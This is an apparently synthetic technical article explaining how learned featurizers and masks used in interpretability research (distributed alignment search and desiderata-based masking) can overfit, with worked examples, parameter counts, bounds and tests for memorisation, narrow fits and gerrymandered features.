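# Overfitting in learned featurizers and masks for interpretability, and how to test for it

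## What learned featurizers and masks are, and how they are scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of this research looks for the part of the network's internal state that holds a particular piece of information, such as the carry digit in a sum or the position of the right answer in a list of options. A *featurizer* is a function that rewrites an internal state in new coordinates, called features, which researchers hope will confine a single concept to only a few of them. A *mask* selects which features to use. Researchers usually learn the featurizer, the mask or both from examples. Whatever they learn this way can overfit, which means it can score well on those examples but reveal nothing about the network.

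### The hypothesis and the swap

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called a *hidden vector*. This vector has 896 entries in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and several thousand in larger models. If later layers use an intermediate quantity that the model has computed by a given layer, that quantity must be somewhere in that layer's hidden vectors.

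Looking for this quantity requires a guess about what it is. The guess is a small algorithm that solves the same task with at least one intermediate step, and the value at that step is a *causal variable*. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate such variables, proposes an algorithm for multiple-choice questions. It first finds the position of the correct option, a number from 1 to 4, which is the causal variable, and then outputs the letter printed at that position. The first step is just a lookup table, so the hypothesis doesn't specify how a network would find the position, only that the network stores it and uses it to fetch a letter.

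A network can carry information that it never uses, so finding the position in a hidden vector does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source* (many papers call the source the counterfactual input), and run the network on both. They copy part of an internal state from the source run into the base run and let the base run finish. This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of what many papers call activation patching. They then run the algorithm on the base with the causal variable set to its value on the source. Agreement between the two outputs over many pairs is evidence that the copied part plays the role in the network that the variable plays in the algorithm.

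Copying has an advantage over adding noise or setting numbers to zero because every copied part has a value that some real input produces. The mixture of the two runs may still be a state that no real input would produce.

### One pair worked by hand

The two inputs in one pair from the benchmark differ only in their answer options. Both state that salmon meat is pink and then ask what colour it is.

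| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A. gray | B. black | C. white | D. pink | D |
| Source | E. gray | Z. black | F. pink | L. white | F |

In the base input, the correct option is at position 4, so the algorithm outputs D. In the source input, it is at position 3, and the algorithm outputs F. If we run the algorithm on the base but force the position to 3, it outputs C, the label of the base's third option. C is the wrong answer to the question, because the text says that salmon is pink and option C is white. The prediction is informative because neither input leads to C by itself.

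The researcher then runs the network on both prompts and takes the hidden vector at the last token, at a chosen layer, from each run. In the base vector, they replace the features that supposedly hold the position with those from the source vector, then let the network finish the base run. If it outputs C, the pair counts as a success. Any other output counts as a failure. D means the swap had no visible effect, while F would suggest that the features carried the finished letter instead of the position.

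The source uses odd letters so that we can use a success on the pair to distinguish features that hold the position from features that hold the letter. If the source had kept the letters A to D and only moved pink to third place, its correct answer would be C, and both kinds of features would lead to C equally well.

### The general recipe

Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden vectors from the base and source runs, $\mathcal{F}$ the featurizer, and $m$ a mask with a 1 for every feature to swap and a 0 for every feature to leave alone. The vector that goes back into the base run is

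$$h^{*}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m\odot\mathcal{F}(h_s)+(1-m)\odot\mathcal{F}(h_b)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In words: featurize both vectors, replace the selected features of the base by their source values, invert the featurizer, and continue the run from the result. The inversion is necessary because the rest of the network works only with the original coordinates. If $m$ is all zeros, $h^{*}$ is simply $h_b$. If $m$ is all ones, $h^{*}$ equals $h_s$ whatever the featurizer is. That last case is *whole-state patching*, and it involves no learning.

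*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show why one shouldn't skip the featurizer and swap the raw entries of the vector. The network computes "$p$ and $q$" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden vector is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, so that $h_1=0.94p-0.34q$ and $h_2=0.34p+0.94q$, and the output is true when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The network gets all four input pairs right.

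With $(0,1)$ as the base, $(1,1)$ as the source, and $p$ as the causal variable, the algorithm predicts "true", because swapping $p$ makes both inputs 1. Swapping only $h_1$ changes it from −0.34 to 0.60 and brings the sum to 1.54, so the output stays false. This swap fails because of the choice of coordinates, even though the network does represent $p$ separately. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that are exactly $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first of these and rotating the vector forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes true, as predicted.

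In a real network nobody knows the right angle in advance, so researchers learn it. The tools for this differ in *expressiveness*, or how many different functions or selections they can represent.

A mask over the raw entries of the hidden vector is the least expressive option. *Desiderata-based masking* (DBM) uses gradient descent to choose which features to swap from a fixed set. These features can be the raw entries, principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents each vector using a very large set of units.

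A rotation can pick out any set of perpendicular directions, including the raw entries. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation, or a few of its directions, by gradient descent on pairs like the one above. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still uses the same sequence of rotating, swapping and rotating back.

A deep invertible network can bend the space as well as rotate it, and more or wider layers let it bend the space in more ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such networks as featurizers in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted featurizer can match any network to any algorithm.

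### From successes to a score

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Write $N_{h\leftarrow h^{*}}(b)$ for the network's output on base $b$ after the intervention, and $A_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)$ for the algorithm's output on $b$ when the causal variable $X$ has its value from source $s$. Over a set $D$ of pairs,

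$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{h\leftarrow h^{*}}(b)=A_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\big],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. The salmon pair contributes a 1 if the network outputs C. It does not matter whether C wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

Mueller and colleagues exclude from $D$ every pair whose base or source the network answers incorrectly. This is reasonable, because a network that fails the task may not be running the algorithm at all, but it can remove a lot of data. Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, correctly answers only 74% of sources that have both a moved answer and random letters, so about a quarter of pairs like the salmon one are dropped. The colour task has just 110 training questions, 50 for validation and 50 in each of two test sets. With 50 pairs, each success adds two percentage points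 to the score.

It also helps to know what a score would be if the method had learned nothing. For the position variable in Gemma-2, Mueller and colleagues report these figures, averaged over several kinds of source:

| Method | Mean IIA over layers | IIA at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS (learned rotation) | 77% | 93% |
| DBM on raw entries (learned mask) | 63% | 84% |
| Whole-state patching | 44% | 77% |

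So the 93% for DAS should be compared with the 77% achieved by copying the whole vector at the best layer, which requires no training. On another of the benchmark's tasks, two-digit addition with the carry digit as the causal variable, DAS averages 31% in Gemma-2, and the benchmark paper describes the Gemma-2 results on this task as at chance.

### Three ways for a high score to mislead

DAS and DBM select features to raise agreement on the training pairs, and IIA then measures agreement. This is common practice in machine learning and carries the usual risk of overfitting. But "overfitting" covers several different problems here, and a test that detects one can miss another.

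A featurizer has **memorised** its training examples if its fit holds only on them. A hidden vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, while a small study has perhaps a hundred pairs, so gradient descent may find directions that happen to give the right output on those pairs and no others. A *held-out test* checks for this by scoring the finished featurizer on examples from the same distribution that were not used to train it or choose its settings. High IIA on the training examples with low IIA on the held-out examples indicates memorisation.

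Diagnosing memorisation requires both the training score and the held-out score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in two versions of a model, with 1,024 training pairs, 256 tuning pairs and 64 held-out pairs. The search used a variant of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap, and it settled on about half of the 4,096 available. Held-out interchange accuracy was 1.6% for one version and 12.5% for the other, or one and eight of the 64 pairs. Scores this low rule out a reliable carry feature of the kind sought, at least at the location searched. They do not by themselves show memorisation, because accuracy on the tuning pairs was also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, and a search that never fitted its training pairs would produce similarly low scores.

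A **narrow fit** holds on new examples of the same kind but fails on examples drawn differently. If every training question has four options with colours as answers, the held-out questions do too, so a feature that depends on some quirk of that format will pass the held-out test. A *cross-distribution test* exposes the problem by using inputs that differ from the training inputs in a planned way.

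Sutter and colleagues trained deep featurizers on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with the other friend's name. The featurizers reached near-perfect IIA on held-out sentences, but IIA was low when the training and test sets had no names in common. Mueller and colleagues apply the same algorithm to school science questions in the same four-option format as the colour task, so those questions might provide a comparable test for that task.

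A featurizer can fail a cross-distribution test for two reasons, which call for different responses. It may have fit an accidental pattern in the training inputs, or the network may do something different on the new inputs, in which case the feature was real on the training inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise the second possibility in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where they ask what follows if a causal variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs that a researcher used to find it. They add that the question matters more as the tools grow more powerful, because this also makes them more capable of overfitting.

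A **gerrymandered feature** is one that the fitting procedure pieced together and the network does not use as a unit, even though the fit holds on new examples of both sorts. This is the hardest case to accept, because a featurizer that generalises has met the usual standards of machine learning.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a toy network in which patching a direction the network doesn't normally use can still change its output. The network has three hidden units and computes its output through the third. Of the other two, one varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the other is connected to the output but dormant, so it normally contributes nothing. Swapping along the direction that combines these two carries the difference between source and base from the varying unit into the dormant one, which passes it on to the output. This has the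 same effect as patching the third unit. Since the match follows from the weights, it holds for every pair of inputs, and no choice of test inputs could distinguish the two patches.

Sutter and colleagues report a more dramatic but less clear case. A deep featurizer reached 100% IIA on the two-friends task in randomly initialised language models. These models had no training and could not do the task, so the featurizer must have been solving it. But that score comes from sentences with familiar names. A learned featurizer did badly on unfamiliar names, so a cross-distribution test might well have revealed the problem.

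A control that changes something other than the inputs can expose a gerrymandered feature. One such control repeats the whole procedure on an untrained network. Another removes the part of a learned direction that has no route to the output and tests whether the effect survives; in the toy network it would not. A third compares the learned swap with whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*, using a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B where the swap was meant to change the model's verdict from "great" to "terrible". On test pairs, swapping a single direction learned by DAS just before the output moved the verdict about three times as far as copying the whole state did. They attribute most of this kind of excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect after the swap has matched what the network itself produces.

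In the colour task, the intended answer is C, but copying the whole state may bring over the source's own answer, F, along with the position. A good featurizer should separate the two better than whole-state patching does, so the gap between 93% and 77% is not suspicious in itself. In the film-review task, the intended answer is the source's own answer, so if patching part of the state scores higher than patching all of it, the result is much harder to explain as better separation.

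## How a learned rotation can memorise a small set of examples

DAS adjusts its directions until swaps succeed on a particular set of input pairs. Whether it can memorise those pairs depends on how freely it can choose the directions and how much swaps along them can change the network's output.

### What DAS fits

Before any learning, the researcher fixes a layer, a token position and a number of directions, $k$. The hidden vector there has $d$ entries. DAS starts from $k$ random directions in this space, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. Training then repeats these steps over the pairs:

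1. Take $h_b$ and $h_s$ from the base and source runs and compute $R^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$. These $k$ numbers measure how far apart the two vectors are along each direction.
2. Move the base vector by those amounts, which gives $h^{*}=h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$. Everything perpendicular to the $k$ directions keeps its base value.
3. Continue the base run from $h^{*}$ and compute the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y^{*})$, where $y^{*}$ is the output that the algorithm predicts and $p(y^{*})$ is the probability the network gives it.
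4. Change $R$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping its columns perpendicular and of length 1. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For the salmon pair, $y^{*}$ is C. If the network gives C a probability of 0.5 after the swap, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. IIA stops improving once C is the most likely answer, but the loss keeps falling as C's probability rises, so training continues to raise it.

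The researcher chooses $k$, the layer and the token position, rather than learning them by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the position of the correct option and half the hidden vector for the answer letter, and fitted DAS separately at every layer and at a few token positions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They always used the last token, but fitted DAS after both the attention step and the feed-forward step of each layer, with $k$ up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary sums. The model has 32 layers, so trying all eight values of $k$ at both steps would mean 512 fits for one variable. The best of 512 fits will look better than a typical one even if none of them captures the variable, which affects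 how to split the data.

### Learning the number of directions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the choice of $k$ with a variant called Boundless DAS. It learns a full rotation of all $d$ coordinates, plus boundaries that mark off a block of them for each causal variable. During training, coordinate $i$ takes on the source's value only in part, with weight

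$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-a}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper boundaries and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature $\beta$ sets how blurred the boundaries are. With boundaries at 0 and 400 and $\beta=50$, coordinate 350 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 450 a weight of 0.27. Wu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1 over the course of training, by which point the two weights are 1 and 0. The blur is there because gradient descent can shift a soft boundary a little at a time, whereas it gets no signal from a hard one. For evaluation they rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

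They applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 entries in each hidden vector. The model had to say yes only if a price was between two given amounts, and one candidate variable was whether the price exceeded the lower amount. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the hidden vector, or roughly 200 to 400 directions, and IIA on separate evaluation examples stayed steady as the number of directions assigned to each variable fell.

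That is some evidence that the remaining directions were unnecessary. But a learned width doesn't guard against memorising, because Boundless DAS fits the boundaries to the same training pairs as the rotation. The objective stated by Wu and colleagues is just the cross-entropy loss, with no penalty for a wide block. In the carry-digit search described earlier, a learned width of this kind still included about half of the directions.

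### Counting the free parameters

A matrix of $k$ columns with $d$ entries each has $dk$ numbers in it, but they are not all free. Fixing the lengths and making the columns perpendicular removes $k(k+1)/2$ of them. Another $k(k-1)/2$ make no difference, because rotating the $k$ directions among themselves leaves the swap unchanged: $RR^{\top}$ depends only on the subspace they span. What remains is

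$$dk-\frac{k(k+1)}{2}-\frac{k(k-1)}{2}=k(d-k).$$

For $d=4096$ and $k=16$ this comes to 65,280.

The first DAS experiments had far more data per parameter than some current ones. Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 training pairs for a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They used 10,000 to 24,000 training pairs for BERT, an older language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. Mueller and colleagues had about 300 training pairs for the colour task, which they made from 110 questions by pairing a question with several kinds of source.

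| Experiment | $d$ | $k$ | Free parameters | Training pairs | Parameters per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network (Geiger and colleagues) | 32 | 16 | 256 | 640,000 | 0.0004 |
| Word entailment in BERT (Geiger and colleagues) | 768 | 256 | 131,072 | 10,000 | 13 |
| Price task in Alpaca (Wu and colleagues) | 4,096 | 200–400 | 0.8–1.5 million | 20,000 | 40–75 |
| Option position in Llama-3.1-8B (Mueller and colleagues) | 4,096 | 16 | 65,280 | about 300 | about 220 |
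| Answer letter in Llama-3.1-8B (Mueller and colleagues) | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4.2 million | about 300 | about 14,000 |

The last column does not measure how much each study overfitted. In the bottom row, DAS had 14,000 parameters for every training pair and still averaged 94% across layers on the benchmark. The count $k(d-k)$ is largest at $k=d/2$, the width used in that row, then falls to zero at $k=d$, where DAS becomes whole-state patching.

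The number of parameters doesn't show what those parameters can do. A swap can only move the base vector part of the way towards the source vector, and this may not affect the later layers. To find out whether DAS could memorise 300 pairs, we have to trace the effect of a swap through to the output.

### How one direction can fit arbitrary pairs

Take a single number as the output, such as the network's score for the predicted answer minus its score for the answer it would otherwise give. Call this number $y$, and write $\Delta=h_s-h_b$ for the difference between the source state and the base state. Swapping along one direction $u$ of length 1 moves the base state by $(u\cdot\Delta)\,u$. If the move is small, $y$ changes by approximately the dot product of the move with the gradient $w$, the vector that lists how sensitive $y$ is to each entry of the hidden vector:

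$$\delta y\approx(w\cdot u)(u\cdot\Delta).$$

The factor $w\cdot u$ measures how strongly the output responds to movement along $u$, and $u\cdot\Delta$ measures how far apart the two states are along $u$. Copying the whole state would change $y$ by $w\cdot\Delta$. We assume for now that every pair has the same gradient.

The formula allows $u$ to have one component along $w$, which lets it affect the output, and another along any difference between source and base, even one that has no effect on the output. The swap then uses that irrelevant difference to change the part of the state that the output depends on.

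Three dimensions are enough to see this. Let $w=(0,0,1)$, so that the output depends only on the third coordinate, and take two training pairs with

$$\Delta_1=(1,0,0),\qquad \Delta_2=(0,1,0).$$

The two states in each pair have the same third coordinate, so copying the whole state doesn't change the output. Suppose the algorithm nonetheless predicts that the output should rise on the first pair and fall on the second. Copying only the component along $u=(0.5,-0.5,0.707)$ produces these changes. For the first pair, $u\cdot\Delta_1=0.5$, so the output changes by $0.707\times0.5=+0.354$. For the second, $u\cdot\Delta_2=-0.5$, so it changes by $-0.354$. Both training pairs get the predicted sign, although the network doesn't use the coordinates in which the states differ.

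A new pair with $\Delta_3=(1,1,0)$ gives $u\cdot\Delta_3=0$ and therefore no change. The direction distinguishes the training pairs from each other, which doesn't help with a pair it was not fitted to.

The same construction works in general. Let $\hat w$ be $w$ scaled to length 1, and let $\Delta_i^{\perp}$ be the part of $\Delta_i$ perpendicular to $w$. Suppose that these parts are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any numbers $c_i$ there is a vector $v$, perpendicular to $w$, with $v\cdot\Delta_i^{\perp}=c_i$ for every pair. Pick a target $t_i$ for each pair, positive or negative at will, set $c_i=t_i-\hat w\cdot\Delta_i$, and let

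$$u=\frac{\hat w+v}{\sqrt{1+|v|^2}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta y_i\approx\frac{|w|\,t_i}{1+|v|^2}.$$

Every effect has the same sign as its target. The vectors perpendicular to $w$ form a space of $d-1$ dimensions, so the argument works for at most $d-1$ pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B this limit is 4,095, far more than the colour task's 300 or so pairs.

Under these assumptions, one direction can overfit as much as sixteen. With $k$ directions the effect is $(RR^{\top}w)\cdot\Delta$, and as long as $k$ is smaller than $d$, a single direction can produce every vector $RR^{\top}w$ that $k$ directions can. So only 4,095 of the 65,280 parameters would matter. The others matter when the gradient varies from pair to pair, or when several answers are possible, as in the colour task with its four letters.

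### Why it doesn't always happen

Getting the sign right isn't the same as changing the answer. Suppose that $n$ pairs have differences of equal length $L$, perpendicular to one another and to $w$, and that all of them need an effect of the same size. The best single direction then gives each pair an effect of

$$\frac{|w|L}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

With two pairs and lengths of 1, this is the 0.354 of the example. With 300 pairs, it is 0.029. A difference of the same length that lay entirely along $w$ would have an effect of 1, so the memorised push is about 3% as strong as a difference the network does respond to. If the network's original answer scores well above the alternative, the swap won't change the answer and will count as a failure in IIA. The loss will still fall slightly, because any push in the right direction lowers it.

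This probably explains why DAS can do well on the colour task with so little data. If the network represents the position of the answer, a direction that carries it has a large effect on all the pairs together, and finding that direction reduces the loss much more than fitting the quirks of 300 separate pairs. Memorising becomes more likely at layers and positions where there is no such direction, or when the hypothesis is wrong. A search over many layers is bound to include some of these cases.

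Correlation between the differences also reduces the freedom. In the example, $\Delta_3=\Delta_1+\Delta_2$, so the effect on the third pair is always the sum of the effects on the first two. If all three were training pairs, no direction could raise the output on the first two and lower it on the third. Prompts written from one template differ in only a few ways, so many of their differences are exactly or nearly sums of other differences.

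Making many pairs from few prompts is an extreme case. In the weekday task of Feucht and colleagues, seven days and offsets from 1 to 14 allow only 98 prompts. These can form more than 9,500 ordered pairs, but at most 97 of the differences between paired prompts are independent. That constrains the fit on pairs, but a direction could still give each of the 98 prompts its own value. The effect on a pair depends on the gap between its two prompts' values, so anything the direction memorised about the prompts would carry over to unseen pairs made from them.

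The assumption that all pairs share a gradient is the weakest step in the derivation. It holds exactly if everything after the swap is linear, which isn't the case in real networks. When each pair has its own gradient, the construction no longer guarantees a solution, though extra directions may partly compensate. The derivation therefore shows that memorising is possible in principle and gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect, but it can't be used to predict the score of a particular fit.

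It also depends on the irrelevant differences being arbitrary. If a coordinate that the output ignores tracked the causal variable on every input, the same method would also work on new pairs, and would produce a gerrymandered feature like the one in the toy network with a dormant unit.

### What helps during training

Adding more pairs is the remedy with the clearest theoretical support. Each additional independent difference shrinks the memorised effect, and once there are more than $d-1$ pairs, the signs can no longer all be arbitrary. The new pairs have to come from new prompts, since re-pairing old ones adds few independent differences. This is easy for tasks built from templates. Wu and colleagues, for example, generated their 20,000 examples automatically.

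The experimental support is weaker. For the benchmark's school science questions, Mueller and colleagues had about 9,000 training pairs, roughly thirty times as many as for the colour task. DAS located the option position in Gemma-2 with an IIA of 76% on average and 88% at the best layer, compared with 77% and 93% on the colour task. So a shortage of pairs does not seem to have limited DAS much on colours. But science questions are harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the task. It would be cleaner to keep the task fixed, train on 50, 100, 200 and more pairs, and check whether the gap between training and held-out IIA closes.

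A **smaller $k$** reduces the parameter count as long as $k$ is below $d/2$, but it can also discard real signal. In an equality network with 16 hidden units, Geiger and colleagues found that IIA rose from 88% with one direction per variable to 97% with two and 100% with eight. These are scores on training data, but a network that small can't memorise 640,000 pairs, so the extra directions must have captured signal that the single one missed. Feucht and colleagues also found that the best $k$ was usually the largest they tried, but they chose $k$ by its score on test pairs, so the reported score is not independent of that choice.

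In Alpaca, by contrast, the blocks shrank, and most of the space turned out to be unnecessary. The right width evidently depends on the variable. A sensible rule is to take the smallest $k$ whose validation score is within noise of the best. But a small $k$ can't be relied on to prevent memorising, because even a single direction can fit the signs of several thousand pairs.

**Early stopping** means checking the fit on validation data during training and keeping the version that does best there. Wu and colleagues checked every 200 steps on 200 separate examples, saved the best rotation, and then scored it on 1,000 further examples. Three passes through 20,000 examples in batches of 64 take about 940 steps, so they had about four checkpoints to choose from in each run. Choosing from so few limits how much luck can inflate the best validation score, though an IIA of 85% measured on 200 examples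 has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Mueller and colleagues instead trained for a fixed eight passes on the colour task, about 40 updates, and added no penalty term to the loss. Such a short run may itself limit memorising, because the small gains from individual pairs take time to add up. Neither set-up isolates the effect of the stopping rule.

With only 50 validation questions, as in the colour task, the standard error at an IIA of 90% is about four points, which is too large to show when memorising begins. Validation loss is better for this because it also reflects shifts in the model's output that are too small to change an answer, so it can start to rise while IIA still looks flat.

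Running several seeds, as researchers usually do it, guards against scores that are too low. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both ran each fit three times from different random starts and reported the best result. Wu and colleagues explain that gradient descent can get stuck short of the best available directions, which is a reason to distrust a low score. This use of seeds doesn't protect against a high score that comes from memorising, and taking the best of three makes such a score slightly more likely.

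Repeated runs are more informative if each one trains on a different sample of prompts and the researcher compares the subspaces. A memorised direction depends on the prompts it was fitted to, so it should change with the sample, while a real feature should come back. For two fits $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the same width, the overlap

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\big\lVert R_1^{\top}R_2\big\rVert_F^2$$

is 1 if the subspaces are identical and averages $k/d$ if they are unrelated, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For $k=16$ and $d=4096$ the unrelated value is 0.4%. New random starts on the same pairs are not enough for this purpose, because both runs may settle on the same memorised solution.

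Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and sums, and found that the overlap between subspaces for the same variable peaked at similar layers. We would not expect this pattern if each fit had only memorised its own examples. Low overlap is harder to interpret, because when $k$ is larger than the feature's dimension, the extra directions can point almost anywhere. Two subspaces that both contain the feature may then overlap only partly.

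## How learned masks overfit

A mask cannot create new directions. It takes the features as they are and selects some of them to swap, which leaves it fewer ways than a rotation has to fit a set of pairs by accident. Under the linear approximation used for rotations, swapping the selected features changes the output by approximately

$$\delta y\approx\sum_i m_i\,w_i\,\Delta_i,$$

where $w_i$ now measures how strongly the output responds to feature $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between source and base in that feature. If the output ignores a feature, $w_i$ is zero and swapping it has no effect, however much it varies. So a mask can't turn an irrelevant difference into a change of output, as the single direction in the three-dimensional example did.

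A learned mask can still select which terms to add up. There are usually many positive and negative terms, so on a small set of pairs some selection of them will add up to the right sign, even if none of the selected features carries the causal variable.

### From logits to a mask

Like Boundless DAS, DBM starts with soft weights and hardens them during training. It gives every feature a number $\ell_i$, its *logit*, and turns it into a weight between 0 and 1:

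$$m_i=\sigma(\ell_i/\beta).$$

Here $\beta$ is again a temperature. Training repeats these steps:

1. Featurize the base and source vectors, and set each feature to $m_i$ times its source value plus $1-m_i$ times its base value. A weight of 0.3 moves the feature 30% of the way.
2. Invert the featurizer, continue the base run, and compute the loss $-\log p(y^{*})+\lambda\sum_i m_i$. The first term is the cross-entropy loss of DAS, and the second is a sparsity penalty that makes every selected feature cost something.
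3. Change the logits slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and lower $\beta$ a little.

After training, the researcher rounds every weight to 0 or 1 and computes IIA with the rounded mask.

Mueller and colleagues lowered the temperature $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.01. A logit of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.52 at the start, 0.73 when $\beta$ reaches 0.1, and more than 0.9999 at the end. So a feature whose logit is barely above zero can end up fully selected.

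The penalty is important because the cross-entropy term doesn't favor including or excluding a feature that has no effect on the output. Without a penalty, small accidents of the training pairs determine the sign of that feature's logit. With one, a feature stays in the mask only if including it lowers the cross-entropy by more than the penalty it adds. Mueller and colleagues used no penalty in their DBM runs, so the size of those masks is a poor guide to how many features the network needs. The strength of a penalty also has to be chosen. When Mueller and colleagues learned masks over connections instead of features, they picked $\lambda=10^{-3}$ from six candidates using a validation set.

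Rounding the mask can also lower its score. Gradient descent optimises the blended state, so if many weights are still near 0.5 when training stops, the rounded mask makes a different intervention from the one that was trained. Scoring the mask on the training pairs before and after rounding helps distinguish this problem from memorisation.

A mask of all ones is whole-state patching, so DBM over raw entries can always match that baseline in principle. But for the answer letter of the colour task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching reaches 99% at its best layer, while DBM reaches at most 94% at any layer. Either gradient descent stopped before reaching a good mask, or it found one that worked better on the training pairs than on the test pairs. The training scores would show which, although five points is a small gap on 50 test questions.

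### Features, weights and connections

The features don't have to be raw entries. With principal components, the data first determine the directions and then determine the selection, so too few examples can do harm twice. Mean IIA for the answer letter in Gemma-2 suggests that they did:

| What DBM selected from | Colour task (110 training questions) | Science questions (2,251 training questions) |
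|---|---|---|
| Raw entries | 84% | 82% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 73% | 70% |
| Principal components | 57% | 78% |

Only the principal components did much worse on the small dataset. Raw entries need no fitting, and other researchers had already trained the sparse autoencoders on separate data. Mueller and colleagues also suspect that fitting the components to so little data made them worse. A sparse autoencoder has a different drawback because it reconstructs the hidden vector only approximately. To keep this error out of the swap, they added back the part of the base vector that the autoencoder had missed.

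A mask can also select weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. A mask entry of 0 then deletes the weight instead of replacing it with a value from another run. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a common way to learn such masks. The method adds random noise to each logit before the sigmoid, stretches the result $s$ to $1.2s-0.1$, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Every $s$ below 0.083 therefore becomes exactly 0, so mask training already includes fully deleted weights and rounding the mask at the end changes less.

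Many interpretability researchers select components or connections instead. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that can do a given task while the rest of the graph receives uninformative values. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted weight masking to this purpose by interpolating each component's output between its values on a normal input and a corrupted one. The arithmetic is the same as in DBM, but the aim is the opposite, because a circuit mask marks what to keep intact and everything outside it gets the value from the corrupted input.

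### How large the search is

There are $\binom{4096}{16}$ ways to select 16 of the 4,096 entries in a hidden vector of Llama-3.1-8B, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 102. We can use this logarithm to calculate how much a mask's training accuracy could differ from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples of the same kind.

For one mask fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two accuracies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on $n$ independent examples to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If there are $M$ masks to choose from, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most $M$ times larger. This step is the *union bound*. Setting the total to 5% gives

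$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

The colour task has 110 training questions, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 10,000 training examples for the benchmark's version of the two-friends task, which gives 0.07. For a mask fixed in advance, the same formula gives 0.13 and 0.014, so most of the possible gap comes from the search. The colour task has about 300 training pairs, but pairs made from the same question are not independent, so the right $n$ is closer to 110.

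A search over pure noise can produce about half of the 0.69 gap. Suppose that no feature carries the causal variable, and that swapping a feature pushes the output towards or away from the predicted answer by a random amount, drawn independently for each feature and example from the same bell curve centered on zero. A mask gets an example right if the pushes from its selected features add up to a push towards the predicted answer, so every mask has a true accuracy of 50%. But if we add up each feature's pushes over 110 training examples and select the 16 features with the largest totals, the resulting mask gets about 87% of those examples right.

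DBM without a penalty can select any number of features, which allows $2^{4096}$ masks and raises $\ln M$ to 2,839. The last two rows of the table cover this case, in which the noise search keeps every feature with a positive total.

| Features selected | Training examples | Largest gap under the bound | Training accuracy on noise | Gap on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 110 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.37 |
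| 16 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 55% | 0.05 |
| Any number | 110 | no limit | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| Any number | 10,000 | 0.38 | 64% | 0.14 |

For a real network the bound is usually much too pessimistic. It counts every mask as a separate chance to be misled, although two masks that share 15 of their 16 features will succeed and fail on almost the same examples. It also covers masks that gradient descent would never reach. And if some features carry the variable, selecting them gives a high true accuracy, which leaves the training score little room to exceed it. As with DAS, there is no sign that the smaller dataset lowered DBM's accuracy on the position variable in Gemma-2. DBM over raw entries averaged 63% on both the colour task and the science questions.

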